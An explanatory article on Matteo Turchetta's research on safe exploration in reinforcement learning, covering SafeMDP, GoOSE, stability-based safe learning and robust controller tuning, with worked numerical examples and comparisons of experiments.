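# Matteo Turchetta's research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning

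## Who is Matteo Turchetta, and what is safe exploration?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning research on learning by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable. Matteo Turchetta has published on it since 2016, mostly with Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich. He studies how a robot or program can collect the experience it needs without breaking a safety rule. He and his co-authors proved guarantees for several of his methods under stated assumptions.

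In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the transitions from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. For a rover on a map, the states might be grid cells and the actions might be moves to neighbouring cells. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

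An RL agent typically discovers that an action is bad by taking it. In a video game, this uses some computing time. But a rover that rolls down a crater wall cannot try again, and letting a car learn about pedestrians this way would be unacceptable. Krause made the same distinction in the abstract of an August 2020 talk, which Stojic (2020) posted in *Seminar* for the company Secondmind. He said that exploration in simulators mainly requires computation, while exploration in the real world is costly and may be dangerous.

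Safe exploration means gathering experience without breaking a safety constraint, a condition that every visited state or action must meet. A common form is $r(s) \geq h$, where $r(s)$ is a safety score for state $s$ and $h$ is a threshold. The agent does not know $r$ in advance, and checking one step at a time is not enough. The floor of a crater may be flat and harmless, but a rover that cannot climb the walls will never leave it. So the agent also needs a safe return, a way back to familiar ground through safe states only.

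An agent that never moves satisfies the safety constraint but learns nothing. In their conference poster *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore set two requirements. Safety means the agent never violates the constraint while exploring, and completeness means it explores the largest region it can safely reach.

### Career and public statements

Turchetta's first paper on safe exploration, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), came out in June 2016 and introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for exploring an unknown map. His doctorate ran from 26 September 2016 to 31 March 2021, according to *Safety and robustness in reinforcement learning*, his profile page at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The page also lists an exchange from September 2018 to September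 2019. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018) posted a short biography in October 2018 that describes him as a PhD fellow at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, supervised by Krause and focusing on robotic systems.

He did part of one project at Microsoft Research in Redmond. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) presents the resulting method, curriculum induction, in which an automatic teacher keeps a learner out of danger. The Max Planck ETH Center and a European Research Council grant for the RADDICS project supported the work. RADDICS uses probabilistic models to make exploration safe in high-stakes applications, according to CORDIS's *Taking reinforcement learning to a whole new level*.

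Turchetta's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), covers two ways an agent with little data and an inaccurate model can do harm. It may do damage while collecting data, or it may fail later because conditions differ from those in training. Turchetta's dblp bibliography includes SafeMDP, its goal-directed successor GoOSE, papers on stable and robust control of physical machines, and CyclesGym, a simulator for learning crop management. The most recent paper listed is a 2025 journal article on safe exploration for nonlinear systems, with Manish Prajapat as first author.

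Much of this was joint work. In his dissertation, Berkenkamp (2019) credited Turchetta with involvement in large parts of the research. David Lindner, a later doctoral student of Krause's, thanked Turchetta in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) as one of four mentors who had shown him how to do good research.

Turchetta's public statements focus on the technical problem. In his ELLIS profile, he writes that many real applications have safety constraints that an agent should never violate, and that he combines control theory with machine learning "to build provably safe learning agents". He gives a broader reason in his thesis, where he writes that most of RL's successes came in simulators, where a poor action hurts nobody, and that moving RL into the world makes it more useful but also increases the harm a bad action can do.

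Turchetta does not appear to have made any public statement on wider AI risk. He has come closest to discussing misuse in the impact statement of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), where he and his four co-authors said they hoped to bring RL closer to high-stakes uses, acknowledged that any technology can be misused, and wrote that "we refrain from speculating further". One NeurIPS referee found that last clause "somewhat off-putting" and asked for a fuller account.

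### How a few measurements become a prediction

An agent that can't test whether a state is safe by visiting it has to infer this from states it has already visited. Krause's group typically does this with a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. Its main component is a kernel $k(s,s')$, which sets how strongly the function's values at two points vary together. The kernel is usually large for nearby points and shrinks with distance.

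Suppose a rover moves along a straight track and a safety score below 0 means that it tips over. Before any measurement the model expects a score of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the kernel be $k(s,s') = \exp(-(s-s')^2/8)$ with positions in metres, so that the correlation is 0.88 at a distance of one metre, 0.61 at two and 0.14 at four. The rover measures a score of 1.2 at position 0 and 1.0 at position 2, with a small noise variance of 0.01. The prediction $\mu(s)$ and its variance $v(s)$ then follow from two formulas:

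$$\mu(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^T(\mathbf{K}+0.01\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}(s)^T(\mathbf{K}+0.01\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the two measurements, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the correlations between the measured points, and $\mathbf{k}(s)$ holds the correlations between the new point and each measured one. In this example $(\mathbf{K}+0.01\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ gives the weights 0.928 and 0.433, so the prediction at 3 metres is 0.325 × 0.928 + 0.882 × 0.433, or about 0.68. The variance formula subtracts the uncertainty explained by the measurements from the original uncertainty.

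| Position | Prediction | Standard deviation | Interval (± 2 standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.82 to 1.58 |
| 2 m | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 3 m | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.13 to 1.49 |
| 4 m | 0.39 | 0.74 | −1.10 to 1.88 |

The last column is a confidence interval, the range that, according to the model, contains the true value with a stated probability. For a single point, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction gives a probability of about 95%. A safety proof requires the intervals to hold at every state and every step at once, so the theory multiplies the standard deviation by a larger factor. Safety depends on the lower end of the interval. The model predicts a positive score at all four positions, but only the first two intervals lie wholly above 0, so a cautious rover would not drive to 3 metres on this evidence.

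A Lipschitz constant $L$ can let the rover go a little further. It limits how fast the score can change with distance, so the scores at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If the score cannot change by more than 0.5 per metre, and it is at least 0.80 at 2 metres, then it is at least 0.30 at 3 metres, and the rover may go there. At 4 metres the lower bound is only −0.20, so the rover may not go there until a measurement at 3 metres raises the bound. The safe set, which contains the states that can be certified as safe with high probability from the data so far, grows outward in this way from the states the rover has already measured.

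The safety guarantee depends on $L$. If the score can change by 1.0 per metre, the guaranteed value at 3 metres is −0.20, and the rover drove there without a valid guarantee. If $L$ is far too large, the rover stays safe but hardly moves.

### Why safety needs a starting point and some regularity

No algorithm can explore safely unless the agent knows at least one safe state at the start, because its first position may already be fatal. Turchetta and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without such a state. They give their agent an initial set of safe states, which may be a single state with an action that leads back to it.

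Besides a safe start, the agent needs some regularity in the safety score. If the score could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, the agent could not infer from its past measurements whether the next state was safe or deadly. It would have to visit the state to find out. The SafeMDP paper therefore assumes that similar states have similar scores. Formally, the safety function has a bounded norm in the function space associated with the kernel, which limits how rough it can be, and it is also Lipschitz continuous.

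Assuming smoothness is often reasonable for the steepness of terrain, but much harder to defend for traffic. In the 2020 curriculum paper, Turchetta and colleagues accept the assumption for certain drones but reject it for autonomous driving, where a tiny change in the controls can cause a collision. In such cases, somebody still has to supply prior knowledge in another form.

### What existed before 2016

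The SafeMDP paper reviews several earlier approaches to safety. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of reaching a set of undesirable states, but the agent had to know that set beforehand. Garcia and Fernández relied on a backup policy that was safe from the start. Others planned for the worst case, which lowers risk but doesn't treat safety as a hard limit.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) introduced the idea of safe return in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. RL algorithms with strong exploration guarantees tend to assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Most physical systems do not satisfy this assumption, since they would break before exploring much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted the agent to policies that leave it able to recover. Their algorithm considers a subset of the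 policies that are guaranteed safe and picks one that favours exploration.

The drawback is that the method may explore less efficiently than the best safe exploration would. Even so, in experiments that included a map of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods. Computation was a more serious obstacle because, according to Turchetta and colleagues, the method has to solve a large linear program at every time step, which is demanding even for small state spaces.

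The other line of work came from Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose each trial in a search for the best input to an unknown function that is hard to evaluate. An engineer tuning a drone's controller might fit a GP to the flights so far, try the settings that look most promising or most informative, and update the model. Ordinary Bayesian optimization can propose settings that crash the drone. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues presented in 2015, permits only settings whose lower confidence bound, extended by a Lipschitz constant, meets the safety threshold. Among the permitted settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the widest confidence interval. Researchers soon used it to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

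SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other between trials, but a rover must drive through the states in between to reach its next measurement, and then be able to get out again. SafeMDP combined SafeOpt's statistics with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to recover.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out in the same month as the SafeMDP paper and listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It grouped safe exploration with distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use, as sources of undesirable behaviour during learning. Turchetta's thesis deals with these two of the five problems. The other three concern the objective itself, which may be wrong or impractical to evaluate often.

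Turchetta also co-authored *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a project that Lindner led. In this setting, the agent can act with little effort but does not know the reward, so it must ask an expert, whose answers take more effort to get. It keeps a statistical model of the reward and a set of candidate policies, and asks the question that should best reveal which candidate is better. It can therefore ignore parts of the reward that would not change the choice of policy. Lindner reports that the method did significantly better than earlier ones in simulated tests, including a driving task and high-dimensional control problems.

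## How can an agent explore unknown terrain without taking an unsafe step?

Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP solves this problem, assuming that there are finitely many states and that the agent knows exactly where each move leads. A rover that chooses "left", for example, always arrives in the cell to its left. The agent can measure the safety score $r(s)$ only in the states it visits, and these measurements are noisy.

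SafeMDP lets the agent enter a state only if the algorithm has certified that the state's safety score is high enough, and the agent can both reach the state from the current safe set and return through certified states. SafeMDP checks the scores and the routes separately, which takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

### One round of SafeMDP

Each round starts with the GP's confidence intervals. SafeMDP keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so new data can raise a state's lower bound $l(s)$ but never reduce it. It then certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies

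$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The worst plausible score at $s'$, less the largest possible drop on the way to $s$, must still meet the threshold $h$.

Suppose the states lie on a line, 1 metre apart, with $h = 0$ and $L = 0.3$. The rover starts at state 1, and its measurements there give a lower bound of 0.5 on the score. The score at state 2 must then be at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so SafeMDP certifies it. The lower bound for state 3 is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so SafeMDP can't certify it yet.

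The rover now has two safe states and must decide where to measure next. A measurement is useful only if a good result could certify a new state, and SafeMDP checks this by using the upper bound instead of the lower one. Suppose the upper bounds are 0.55 at state 1 and 0.9 at state 2. The best plausible result at state 1 would leave state 3 at −0.05, so measuring there again couldn't certify state 3. The best result at state 2 would put state 3 at 0.6. State 2 is therefore an "expander", a safe state that could enlarge the safe set. If there are several expanders, SafeMDP picks the one with the widest confidence interval, because its score is the most uncertain. The rover takes the shortest safe path to that state, measures the score and updates the model.

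Suppose this raises the lower bound at state 2 to 0.7. State 3 must now score at least 0.4 and state 4 at least 0.1, so the rule certifies both. But SafeMDP adds only states that are one move away from the previous safe set, so state 3 joins in this round and state 4 in the next.

If state 3 lies at the foot of a ledge that the rover can drop down but not climb, SafeMDP excludes it, however good its score. It also excludes state 4, which the rover can reach only through state 3. But if a track runs from state 4 back to state 1, SafeMDP may include state 3, because the rover could return through state 4, which SafeMDP has certified even though the rover has not yet entered it.

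Exploration ends when there are no expanders left or when the score at every expander is known to within a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in the SafeMDP paper guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent both never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, to accuracy $\epsilon$, after finitely many measurements. The user chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of failure. The bound on the number of measurements rises with the size of the region and with $1/\epsilon^2$, and it is larger when the score can change rapidly from state to state.

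The "whole" region here includes only states that an agent could certify as safe using $L$, so it can leave out states that are in fact safe. Suppose every state on the line has a true score of 0.2, which makes the entire track safe. With $L = 0.3$, even an exact measurement at state 1 guarantees only −0.1 at state 2, so the rover never leaves its starting point. Under the theorem, this still counts as complete exploration.

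The guarantee also depends on very wide confidence intervals. SafeMDP's interval runs $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, and the theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how rough the safety function can be, $t$ counts the measurements, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide about the function. Take $\delta = 0.05$, 100 measurements and a value of just 1 for $\gamma_t$. The interval then extends more than 360 standard deviations in each direction. A rover with intervals this wide would hardly move.

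### The Mars simulation

Turchetta and colleagues experimented on a real elevation model of a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, divided into 1-metre cells. The patch had a flat area where the rover started, a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but set the safety threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. The rover could therefore climb at most about 47 centimetres per cell.

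Safety here depends on the direction of travel, since the rover may be able to go down a slope that it can't go up. The researchers therefore added an artificial state for each action, which let them apply SafeMDP unchanged to moves as well as places. They modelled the heights with a GP and used the height differences to assess the safety of each move.

Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The four baselines failed in different ways:

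| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety threshold but no safe return | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Safe return but no safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after exploring for a while |
| Safety and safe return but no expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

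The result is good evidence that the agent needs both the threshold and the way back. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the algorithm run on the map was less conservative than the one in the proof. The researchers fixed $\beta$ at 2, which by the paper's formula gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. They also used the GP's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Finally, they tuned the GP's settings because they could not otherwise get both safety and satisfactory exploration with 1-metre cells.

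They used a fixed value because a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very conservative, since each step beyond the known safe set uses up part of a "probability budget" for failure. They wanted to show that less cautious settings could be safe in practice. With the fixed value, they aimed for safety in each iteration separately, which Moldovan and Abbeel had also settled for.

This is a big concession because if each of 525 steps carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be above 99%. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) makes the same objection to per-step guarantees, that an agent will take a dangerous action if it runs for long enough. The Mars rover did much better than this calculation suggests, because the risks are not independent and most steps cross ground the rover already knows. But its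 success on one map is an experimental result that Theorem 1 does not cover.

### GoOSE and the search for one safe decision

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) therefore introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. GoOSE checks only whether the decision proposed for the task is safe.

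GoOSE is an add-on to an outside algorithm, called an oracle. The oracle proposes a decision, such as a place to visit or a controller setting to try, and need not account for safety. GoOSE compares the proposal with two sets. The pessimistic safe set uses the lower confidence bounds and contains the decisions that are safe with high probability. The optimistic safe set uses the upper bounds, less a margin $\epsilon$, and contains the decisions that might still turn out to be safe. To be in either set, a decision must also be one the agent can reach and return from.

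If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safe measurements until the proposal either joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the oracle has to propose something else.

GoOSE chooses these measurements based on the proposal. A scoring rule ranks the uncertain states by how useful they would be to learn about, for example by the length of the most optimistic path from each one to the goal. GoOSE takes the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the safe set could certify immediately, and measures at the most uncertain safe state that could certify them. If the rule ranks all states equally, the search is the same as SafeMDP's. The safety guarantee holds for any ranking, so a bad one wastes measurements but doesn't endanger the agent.

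GoOSE also expands the safe set faster. In the example above, a lower bound of 0.7 at state 2 certified states 3 and 4, but SafeMDP added only state 3. GoOSE repeats the expansion within the same round until it can add no more states, so it adds state 3 and then state 4, one move further on. It would also add state 5 if the model's own lower bound were at least 0.6 at state 3 or 0.3 at state 4. On a chain where each state certifies the next, GoOSE adds all the states in one round, while SafeMDP needs a round for each.

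Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on Bayesian optimization problems. GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster than SafeOpt and its successor StageOpt, which spent many trials on the edge of the safe set even when the best setting lay well inside it.

They then tested GoOSE on 800 synthetic grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 cells, where it had to find a safe path from a start to a goal. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. The comparison slightly favors GoOSE, since SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account and finds the path only as a by-product of exploring everything.

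SEO was a tougher rival. Wachi, Sui and colleagues presented it in 2018 as SafeExpOpt-MDP, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*. SEO plans twice, once as if every uncertain state were safe and once as if every one were unsafe. Where the expected rewards of the two plans differ widely, further exploration is worthwhile. In their own grid-world test, averaged over 100 simulations, SEO earned 0.774 of the best possible reward after exploring 7.4% of the states. SafeMDP earned 0.701 after exploring 10.6%, although the results varied a lot between runs.

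The comparison on Martian terrain used 64 scenarios from 16 locations, on maps with sides of 1 to 1.5 kilometres. The researchers gave the GP a head start by fitting its settings to 1,000 noisy measurements per map, which on a real mission could come from satellite images. All figures are averages relative to SafeMDP:

| SafeMDP = 100% | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
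| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE's route took about 18 times as much driving effort as SEO's, which matters a great deal if driving uses more energy than measuring. SEO is designed to limit driving effort, while GoOSE is designed to limit measurements and may send the rover back and forth between them. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to distant states. But SEO needed almost 14 times as much computing time per iteration as GoOSE, and it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists. GoOSE has that guarantee in theory, but these experiments again departed from the proof by fixing $\beta$ at 3, which in this paper means three standard deviations, and by using the GP's intervals directly because the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate.

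### Later methods with the same predictable moves

Wachi and Sui (2020) introduced SNO-MDP in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* to maximize reward over time, which neither SafeMDP nor GoOSE is designed to do. The agent first expands the safe set, using SafeMDP's rules and GoOSE's pair of pessimistic and optimistic sets, and then maximizes reward inside the certified region. Wachi and Sui proved that the resulting policy is close to the best safe one. An optional stopping rule ends the first phase early, so the agent need not explore the whole region.

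The GP is a bottleneck because its computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced it with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, updates this average in constant time, however much data the agent has collected. But averaging over a neighbourhood blurs the differences within it, which adds some uncertainty that never disappears. The agent therefore expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations.

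In a simulation on Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues also report that it certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 compared with 674. The 1,979 states can't all be different places, because the map was a 40 by 40 grid with 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The gain in speed does not depend on this count.

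The same test shows why the choice of $\beta$ matters. SNO-MDP, with $\beta$ fixed at 4.1, broke the safety constraint once while exploring, while CoLSafe-MDP, which used the interval from its own proof, never broke it.

### When the rover slips or does not know its own moves

All these methods assume that the agent ends up where it meant to go. On sand, a rover heading for a certified cell may slide into an uncertified one beside it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to random transitions whose probabilities the agent knows.

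Their main change is to the test for safe return. An action passes only if it has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. The algorithm removes every state without such an action, then checks the remaining states again, since each removal may have cut off another state's route back. From the states that remain, the agent can always return eventually, although repeated slips may make the return slow.

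Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials in eight simulated environments. The rover moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal cells. A version of GoOSE that checked the safety of its next intended cell reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the safety constraint in the other 65%. Their method reached the goal in every trial without a violation. The noise was extreme, but the test shows that GoOSE does not stay safe when the rover slips.

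In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that doesn't know what its actions do, though each action always has the same result from the same state. They dropped the safety score and called a state safe if the agent can get back from it to the initial safe set. Their method assumes that the same action has similar results in similar places. Suppose driving north from one spot takes the rover to point P, and the results of an action can differ by at most 1.2 times the distance between the starting points. Driving north from half a metre away must then end inside a circle of radius 0.6 metres around P. Each earlier move gives another such circle, and the true result lies where they all overlap. The move is safe if every state in the overlap is safe.

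This guarantee holds with certainty if the assumed limit is correct. But it would not hold at a cliff edge, where moving a few centimetres can make the agent fall.

The hardest case is when transitions are both unknown and random. For this case, Roderick and colleagues proved that their algorithm, ASE, stays safe throughout training and learns a policy close to the best safe one. They did this by starting from different information than SafeMDP, which is given where each action leads and has to learn which places are dangerous. ASE is instead given which actions are immediately dangerous, and has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to a position where only dangerous ones remain.

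ASE also needs information about which situations are alike. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before trying a high one. Since the same step has the same effect on both ropes, the walker can learn how to cross and turn back on the low one. This works only if the agent can find a close enough match in its safe set for every step of a return journey.

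Finally, ASE needs a known minimum probability for every possible outcome of an action. Without one, the agent could never be sure it had seen everything an action might do. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 10%, the chance of missing a particular one in 50 tries is at most about 0.5%.

With this knowledge, ASE reached no unsafe states in a grid world or in a simple platform game. Three standard learning algorithms without safety rules reached averages of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are strong, but argue that a guarantee this strict requires them. An engineer can't use ASE without being able to say in advance which situations are alike and which actions are immediately dangerous.

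## How can learning be kept safe on a physical machine?

A rover can stop while its computer calculates the next move, but a pendulum balanced upright falls as soon as its motor stops correcting it. Such a machine also has continuous states instead of a grid of them, and the agent has only an approximate model of how it responds to actions. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) addressed these problems in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, where they defined safety as stability, a concept from control theory.

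Under a given policy, a machine has a region of attraction. If the machine starts in this region, it stays there and eventually settles at its goal state. For a self-driving car, the goal might be to drive at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. Whether a state is safe depends on the policy, since a good controller can keep a pendulum upright from an angle at which a poor one would let it fall. The agent can enlarge the safe region by improving its policy, but a bad update can make its current state unsafe.

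### A quantity that must fall at every step

To find a region of attraction, control engineers use a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Suppose $v$ falls at every step from every state where $v(x) \leq c$, except the goal itself. The machine then stays in this set of states, because leaving would require $v$ to rise above $c$, and eventually reaches the goal. The agent therefore only has to check one step from each state, instead of simulating the machine forever.

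The 2017 theory assumes that someone supplies $v$. For a mechanical system, the sum of kinetic and potential energy is a good candidate. Another is the total future cost under the policy, if every state away from the goal has a positive cost. But in slides from 2018, Berkenkamp warned that "Finding the right Lyapunov function is difficult!" and pointed to later work that trains a neural network to serve as one.

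The agent has a rough prior model of the machine, for example from physics, and uses a GP to learn the model's errors. For each state $x$ this gives a predicted next state $\mu(x)$ with an uncertainty of $\beta\sigma(x)$ on either side. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks the points of a grid and requires a safety margin to cover the gaps:

$$v(\mu(x)) + L_v\,\beta\sigma(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

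The left side is the worst plausible value of $v$ after one step. $L_v$ limits how fast $v$ changes with distance, and $L_{\Delta v}$ limits how fast the one-step change in $v$ varies from state to state. The grid tolerance $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.

Suppose $v(x) = x^2$ and a machine is at $x = 1$, where $v$ is 1. The model predicts a next state of 0.8, plus or minus 0.1. With $L_v = 2$, the worst plausible next value of $v$ is 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84. If $L_{\Delta v} = 6$ and the grid tolerance is 0.02, the state passes because 0.84 is below the limit of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit drops to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and the same state fails, although the machine behaves identically. To pass on the coarser grid, the agent would need enough data to shrink its uncertainty from 0.1 to less than 0.03.

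Fine grids soon become too large to be practical. With a tolerance of 0.02, it takes 50 points to cover a line from −1 to 1. At 50 points per dimension, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 2,500 points, while a robot arm with six state variables needs 15.6 billion. Both counts are underestimates, because distance in the theorem is the sum of the deviations in all dimensions, so each dimension needs a finer grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this "curse of dimensionality" and suggest adapting the grid's resolution to the problem.

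### Learning without leaving the region

The agent starts with a policy that stabilizes the machine in a small region around the goal. It certifies a region by finding the largest $c$ for which every grid point with $v(x) \leq c$ passes the check. It then considers experiments, each consisting of a state in the region and an action to try there. The action may differ from the policy's, as long as the worst plausible next state is still inside the region, because the policy can then bring the machine back. The agent runs the experiment with the most uncertain outcome, because it is the most informative. It adds the result to the GP, improves the policy, certifies a new region and repeats the process.

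Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, an idealized version of this loop never leaves the true region of attraction. They also proved that, after finitely many measurements, this version explores at least as much as a hypothetical baseline that follows the same safety rule but is given the value of $v$ after each safe experiment to within a chosen accuracy. The exploration result assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified region and take a measurement there.

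The idealized version must find the policy with the largest certifiable region, which is computationally intractable. The practical version improves the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for failing the safety check, then certifies a region. If the region shrinks, the agent can return to the previous policy. The safety guarantee still holds because the agent collects data only inside a certified region, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to explore everything it safely could.

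The researchers tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

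As in the SafeMDP experiments, the researchers fixed $\beta$ at 2, so the guarantee covers each state separately but not all states jointly. The pendulum also has only two state variables, so the test gives little evidence about larger machines.

### Controllers that survive a change of conditions

A certificate of this kind applies to the machine that produced the data. If someone later attaches a payload to a drone or flies it in wind, its dynamics change and the certificate may no longer hold. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) studied this problem in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*. A robust controller still works when conditions change after training. Good performance does not guarantee this, since a classic result in control theory shows that a controller can be optimal for a noisy system and still be arbitrarily close to instability.

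They measured robustness in two ways. The gain margin is how far one can scale the controller's commands up or down before the machine becomes unstable. With a lower gain margin of 0.6, for example, the controller still works when the motor delivers only 60% of the commanded effort. The delay margin is the longest delay in the sensor readings that the controller can tolerate.

Engineers normally calculate these margins from a model, but Turchetta and colleagues estimated them by trials. Suppose there are 15 candidate delays, from 10 to 150 milliseconds in steps of 10. The experimenter places the pendulum near upright and runs the controller with a delay of 80 milliseconds. If it stays balanced, the next test uses 120. If that fails, the next uses 100, and if that succeeds, the last uses 110. Four tests are enough because longer delays bring a stable machine closer to instability. The researchers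 searched for the gain margin in the same way, and counted a delay or gain as tolerable only if the pendulum was stable in five separate five-second runs.

This search finds the margin by making the controller fail, so it doesn't meet the safety requirement of the 2017 paper. It suits a small laboratory pendulum, which can fall without damage, but an engineer could not use it unchanged on a fragile machine.

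Since performance and robustness can conflict, there may be no single best controller. Turchetta and colleagues therefore looked for the Pareto set, the controllers that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. For example, suppose there are three controllers. A scores 0.9 for performance and 0.2 for robustness, B scores 0.7 and 0.6, and C scores 0.6 and 0.5. A and B are in the Pareto set, but C is not, because B is better on both measures.

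Bayesian optimization then tries the controller for which its GP predicts the largest expected increase in the area covered on a chart of the two measures. Controllers A and B together cover an area of 0.46, which contains every point that A or B matches or beats on both measures. A new controller scoring 0.8 and 0.5 would raise the area to 0.49. An engineer can choose from the resulting set of controllers based on how much conditions are likely to change.

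The experiments used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod attached to the arm's end. The algorithm had to find four numbers that translate the angles and speeds of the arm and rod into a motor voltage. In the first experiment, the researchers trained five controllers per method in simulation, with 200 iterations each. They then ran each controller five times on the real pendulum under four conditions. A run failed if the rod tilted by more than 20 degrees.

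| Failure rate on the real pendulum | Trained for performance only | Performance and delay margin | Performance and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added change | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Motor noise | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Sensor noise | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 g of extra mass | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The gain margin worked much better than the delay margin, possibly because its estimates were less noisy. All methods in the comparison had the same number of iterations, but the robust methods also ran extra trials in each iteration to measure the margins. These extra trials are a disadvantage on hardware, where every trial takes time and wears out the machine.

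In the second experiment, the researchers trained directly on the real pendulum for 70 iterations. With 5 grams of extra mass, neither the robust controller nor the one trained for performance failed. With 9 grams, or with 10 grams and a rod 8 centimetres longer, the controller trained for performance failed in all five runs, typically after about four seconds, while the robust one never failed.

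The paper states that the robust controller "consistently" outperformed the other one, but its results include an exception. With 5 grams of extra mass and noise in both motor and sensors, neither controller failed, and the robust one had the worse average reward, −0.366 compared with −0.259. This experiment also tested only one controller per method, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training. The simulation results are stronger evidence because they cover five controllers per method.

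### Planning a way back at every step

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), including Turchetta, introduced SafeMPC in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. The algorithm avoids checking a whole region on a grid. It uses model predictive control, which means that at each step it plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. SafeMPC accepts a plan only if it ends in a known safe region, where a backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

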